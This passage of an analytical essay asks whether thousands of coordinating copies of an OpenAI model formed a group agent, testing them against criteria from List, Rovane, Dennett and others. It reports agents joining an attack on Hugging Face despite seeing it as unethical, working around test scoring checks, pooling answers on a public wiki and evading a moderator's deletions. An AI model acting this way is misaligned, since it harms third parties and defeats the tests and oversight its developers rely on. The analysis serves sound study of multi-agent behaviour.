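The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are accurate, most agents seem to have joined because they expected to find something useful for passing the test, and only a minority because another agent had told them to or because they wanted to help. Still, Wijk and colleagues saw no agents using the others' work without contributing, and most agents shared their findings freely even when this did not help their own tasks.

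### Evidence of separate interests

The agents treated each other as separate parties. They used their own names, and some worried about impostors. A few struck bargains. For example, two agents each agreed to watch a file for the other in case one of them crashed. One agent considered not posting a method on the board until it had got what it wanted, apparently because wider use might get the method blocked. Another recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part.

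These cases show that the members had their own aims, which List allows in a group agent. Evidence that a group is not an agent has to come from the group's own beliefs, aims and decisions.

Duplicated work is better evidence of this kind. PHASEONE[big] complained of "too many duplicate efforts", which suggests that one part of the group often acted without using what another part knew. One reason is that the board grew too large for an agent to read in full, though agents could still search it. By the evening of 9 July, the list of its top-level entries alone took up 14 megabytes, probably millions of tokens.

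The group also failed at its common aim of finding a general way to pass impossible tasks. That failure alone is weak evidence about unity. Wijk and colleagues also could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. But they credit the group with some results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved, even with a very long life, partly because some experiments ended the run of the agent that tried them.

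### How the group fares under each criterion

List's conditions fit some of the teams better than the whole board. The team that restored its missing file had a record of who owned what, a plan, and a rule that changed what its members did. The agents on the board as a whole had a common aim and could act on it, but the record guided them only in some cases.

Rovane requires a commitment to resolving conflicts, which the group showed inconsistently. One agent considered emailing a stranger to ask for access to some data, wondered whether that was appropriate, and asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the idea as manipulative and the first obeyed, so one member's objection settled what the group did. But the agent that refused to join the attack changed only its own behaviour, although a group committed to resolving its conflicts would have had to deal with its objection. Many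 others noticed that the attack was outside their task or unethical and carried on, and one gave as a reason that its peers were doing it.

An observer could have predicted a good deal by treating the board as an intentional system, in Dennett's sense. On the afternoon of 11 July, an observer who knew only that the board had turned to Hugging Face could have predicted what most of its active agents would do. Predicting which agent would refuse, hesitate or overwrite another's work required knowing what was in each agent's context. But an observer could also have predicted much the same rush without treating the board as an agent, by assuming that each agent wanted to pass its test and would read about promising leads on the board.

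The causal test of Kenton and colleagues requires an experiment that changes what the agents' actions achieve and records which agents adapt. Wijk and colleagues could not run one on the main model because OpenAI had shut off access to it. The transcripts give mixed evidence. PHASEONE[big] seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents reported finding no link to what it was looking for, which suggests that its decisions responded to what others had learned. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have just stopped running. The volunteers' decisions served the group's goal, but 49903 served its own goal in its last decision.

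Arbel and colleagues count twins as one agent if both are happy when either succeeds. Most of these agents fit that description poorly. Concern for peers seems to have been an addition to each agent's wish to pass its own task, and to have outweighed that wish most easily when the task already looked hopeless. Counting by Chalmers's threads gives about 1,200 agents or more, with PHASEONE[big] and its predecessor counted separately.

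Judged by all the criteria, the agents seem to have formed a loose organisation in which a few teams came close to being group agents. David Rein, a METR researcher who did not work on the investigation, called it a "complex mini-society of AIs", according to Mother Jones. That description seems about right, and it implies that the organisation as a whole was probably not an agent, since societies usually are not.

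### What the group learned from its mistakes

Coherence is a separate question, and nobody tested whether the board's probabilities added up or its preferences formed cycles. The agents corrected some mistaken beliefs and spread others. When the agents' environments began to reset unexpectedly, one early theory was that a shortage of memory was the cause. It lost support after other agents posted counterexamples. But a later agent wrongly predicted when the next wave of resets would come and persuaded others to rush their plans.

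The agents did not correct a larger mistake. They concluded from a published paper about the test that the scoring included a check that OpenAI had not used. Hundreds of them spent days working around this supposed check. The agents agreed that it existed, and more messages between agents who had all read the same paper did not expose the error.

The group changed its rules in response to losses, without any training or help from a developer. One agent volunteered for a dangerous experiment and never reported back. The others posted warnings not to repeat it, and agents became much more careful about similar attempts. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages so that others could check who had sent them. Nineteen agents had adopted signatures within about two and a quarter hours of the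 first signature, although at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

This is a limited form of coherence pressure, since a clash between instances led to a rule that made later clashes less likely, at least among agents that read the board. The pressure was also weaker than in a firm. The agents had separate budgets and scores, so when two of them worked against each other, no shared account recorded the loss.

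### Similar copies with similar incentives

Much of what happened can be explained without a group mind. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model working on the same kind of task, and many were stuck. Copies in that position tend to have the same ideas. A reader of Cotra's essay on the incident in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, using communication as a means to that end.

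The transcripts contain good evidence for this. PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had already set up a message board about five hours earlier. One agent announced a personal mailbox on 9 July that nobody used, and about five hours later another agent came up with the same idea, apparently independently. Agents also understood terse messages that seemed to contain too little context. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to similar AIs working on similar tasks.

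Similarity explains only part of the agents' behaviour, because they also influenced each other. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of a confirmed success, as the news spread on the board. A shared wish to pass the test also does not explain why an agent would use the end of its run to gather information it would never see.

Training might explain why the agents looked united. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could have led them to treat messages from strangers as instructions. The group would then look united because every copy had the same habit of being helpful. But the investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, so this remains a guess. All the agents ran on OpenAI's models, so it is also unclear whether another developer's models would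 have behaved the same way.

### Pooled answers on a public wiki

A second case came to light soon afterwards. Collusion.wiki documents about 18,000 posts on public websites, most of them on a nearly abandoned German wiki, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had timed research questions to answer, and many received questions that others had already answered. They pooled their results under more than 3,700 names they had given themselves. According to Simon Willison's timeline, about 13,000 of the edits were made in the week from 16 June. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup page with a name that would come last.

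Agents need less unity to pool answers than to run a project. Any agent gains from reading an answer, whatever the others want. Posting one is harder to explain, because it helps only agents that come later, but an agent that expected its copies to act as it did would have a selfish reason to post. A heading in *Agents coordinating without being told to*, an article on the case by the company noze, calls the wiki "a focal point, not a consciousness". A focal point is a place where people meet because each expects the others to go there, and copies of one model should be unusually good at finding one.

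The evidence is thinner than in the July case. The researchers had the posts but not the reasoning behind them, and they do not know whether the agents were in training or taking a test. They think these agents were distinct from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Volunteers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds are a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers have not yet linked most of the new sites to any company.
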